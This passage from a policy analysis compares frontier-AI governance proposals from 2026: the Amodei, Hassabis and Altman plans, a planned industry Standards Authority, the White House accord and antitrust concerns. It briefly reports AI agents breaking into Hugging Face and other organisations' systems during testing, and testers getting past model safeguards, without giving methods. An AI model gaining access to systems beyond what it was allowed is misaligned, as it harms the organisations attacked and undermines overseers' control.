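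In a Financial Times article that Axios summarises, Sam Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that complied would gain access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI had published a separate blueprint for American law on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and incorporate recent state laws into a federal law that would then override state law.

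| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Who tests | Qualified third parties, as well as the developers | The body, with federal agencies and the National Labs for national security | Independent testers, with no organisation named |
| What follows a failure | The agency can block or withdraw the model from the start | No binding consequence at first; later, no deployment in the United States | Possible loss of certification, and with it access to frontier models and markets |

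Suppose outside testers got past the classifier on Alder, the imagined model, as in the earlier example. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could forbid the release until the developer fixed the problem. Under Hassabis's plan, the developer could still release Alder during the voluntary stage. Once the compulsory stage began, it could not deploy Alder in the United States, but the rule as he worded it does not cover other countries or use inside the company. Under Altman's plan, the outcome would depend on how much the developer needed certification. A company that already had its own frontier model and plenty of customers at home might not need it much.

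Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough time for automated tests and laboratory questions, but probably not for organising a new trial with 200 novices.

A test before release would also come too late for some of the dangers the companies were about to face. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month during a type of test that companies normally run before release. To prevent the break-in, an agency or standards body would have needed authority over training and internal testing.

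### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to set up a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for it, but the effort stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes it to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

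They had started talking before Amodei called for coordination in a further essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. They gave its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and 李 lists four functions:

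- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- qualifying the organisations and people who audit AI developers.

Defining the voluntary commitments more precisely could do the most to make the companies' frameworks converge. The authority might decide, for example, that "meaningful" help with a biological weapon means at least 15 more successes per 100 novices than with 2021 tools. The two companies that reached opposite conclusions about Alder in the earlier example would then have to agree. But if the authority only clarified what each company had already promised, OpenAI's halt at the Critical level and Anthropic's conditional delay would become more precise and remain just as different.

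The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work. Several members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests, but it was still undecided how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. If both tested the same model by different methods, it could pass one test and fail the other, which common standards are supposed to prevent.

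The authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were undecided.

The Forum already brings the three companies together and has similar aims. According to 李, the main difference is that the authority would have more power to carry out its decisions and could take part in testing directly. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to worries about risk. The Forum's record partly supports this scepticism, since its members had three years to turn shared guidance into shared requirements.

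Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. Government oversight makes FINRA membership hard to refuse, and the plan doesn't include any. An authority that three companies created by agreement would have only the powers they gave it, and any of them could presumably leave.

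The working group had discussed candidates from both Republican and Democratic administrations, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. It had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. METR has an agreement to examine OpenAI's models, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the authority would need conflict-of-interest rules before either could help judge OpenAI.

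As of early December 2026, the authority was still a plan. OpenAI had confirmed only that the companies were working on a standards body, and none of the three had announced its launch. A news aggregator's claim that the authority opened in early October is unconfirmed.

### What the government and companies did in the meantime

At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order on government access to advanced models before release. According to Tam, the federal approach was still largely voluntary in November and included a framework for government evaluations of cybersecurity. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before deployment, or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law. Voluntary access can give the government warning about a model before its public release, but it does not give companies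 a common threshold. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic the same month suggests that it did not make the government's response predictable either.

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by a London law firm, Amodei's September essay proposed a different kind of access, in which outside evaluators would have a permanent place inside each company to verify its safety measures. The essay also proposed coordination on standards among developers and among governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for that coordination, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with permanent access could observe training and internal tests, which an examination shortly before release would miss. But each company negotiates its own terms, so no common rule could settle the dispute over OpenAI's November programme.

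Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and a strong motive to find faults, and Amazon's researchers were among those who had already got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Rivals would also have a motive to exaggerate their findings, especially if doing so could delay a competitor, so someone independent would have to review the results.

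On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. Nvidia and xAI are not members of the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign the accord.

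The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, it is to announce a process for internal controls, which should ensure, among other things, that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
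- By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.
- By then, it will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These promises are more definite than most in the voluntary frameworks, and the control on unexpected access addresses the summer's incidents. But "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor could confirm that two companies had followed their standards even if one tolerated far more risk than the other. The timing is also awkward because the companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, while the authority that would qualify auditors might not exist until 2027.

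Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check developers' risk management. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Florida in December.

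On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, guidelines backed by King Charles. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles give developers and the companies that deploy their models "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" but are not meant to shape a regulatory system. The article also reports that Hassabis, who had become chair of Google DeepMind after he stopped running Google's AI work in August, intended to spend more time on policy.

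### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a post on 13 September, quoted by The Straits Times, that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere competes with these companies and its framework does not cover biological weapons. But his concern is reasonable, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require, as Axios pointed out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply.

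Hassabis's design partly answers this objection by exempting less capable models, including those from most start-ups and universities, and by giving independent experts a majority on the board. The authority that the three companies were planning in September might keep these protections, but its membership rules were still undecided, so Cohere could reasonably wait to see them before accepting the answer.

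Leaving developers of open models out of the first round would spare them the cost of compliance, but they might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Their absence would also weaken the standards, because testing before release is more valuable for an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw. Hassabis's promise of seats for open-source representatives would let them participate, but it does not address what the body should do if the developer of a dangerous open model declines to take part.

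### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements among rivals because companies can use them to keep prices high or products off the market. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver of American antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

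The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method for testing whether a model helps novices make a weapon leaves each company free to compete. An agreement to delay the next generation of models for six months would deprive customers of products they might want, even if safety was the only motive. Most of the planned authority's work on testing, incident reports and auditors carries less legal risk than the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be able to arrange.

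Government oversight would help, because a public agency could check that a standard served safety and did not merely exclude competitors, and a law could state which agreements were allowed. The three companies went ahead without oversight, which made their plan quicker to carry out but harder to defend against Ferguson's objection.

### Voluntary standards or binding ones

Other critics thought a voluntary body would be too weak. In September, Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, as a critic of industry self-policing. Under ARI's proposal, a federal regulator would set the standards, using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set. If an imminent threat outpaced the standards, the government could intervene under an emergency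 power, subject to prompt court review.

A rule against lowering standards would prevent a change like Anthropic's in February, when it withdrew its central pledge. It could also lock in a test that had become outdated as models advanced. A regulator would need to be able to replace such a test without lowering the level of safety it was meant to ensure, and someone would have to judge whether the replacement was equivalent.

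The companies do not present their authority as an alternative to law. Amodei's June proposal called for compulsory tests, and Hassabis's voluntary stage was supposed to lead to compulsory ones. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies separately renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November. With no federal law in prospect, a voluntary body could develop methods that a regulator might later adopt. METR made the same case for responsible scaling policies in 2023, and some laws followed. The danger is that lawmakers treat the body's existence as a reason to delay legislation.

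Meta and Nvidia objected from the other side. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. A company whose model causes a disaster could lose its customers and face lawsuits, but these incentives did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations' systems in the summer. Huang called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and "not grounded on science". That is an argument against some of the reasons for a standards body, but not against testing whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

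Both companies signed the White House accord two weeks later, so they accept some outside scrutiny. The accord lets each signatory choose its auditor and write its own internal standards, whereas a standards body could impose a common test. Meta's refusal would matter more than Nvidia's, because Meta is a Forum member and competes with the three founders in developing frontier models. If Meta stayed outside, the authority's standards would bind at most three of the Forum's six members unless Amazon or Microsoft joined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly praised Hassabis's proposal in July.
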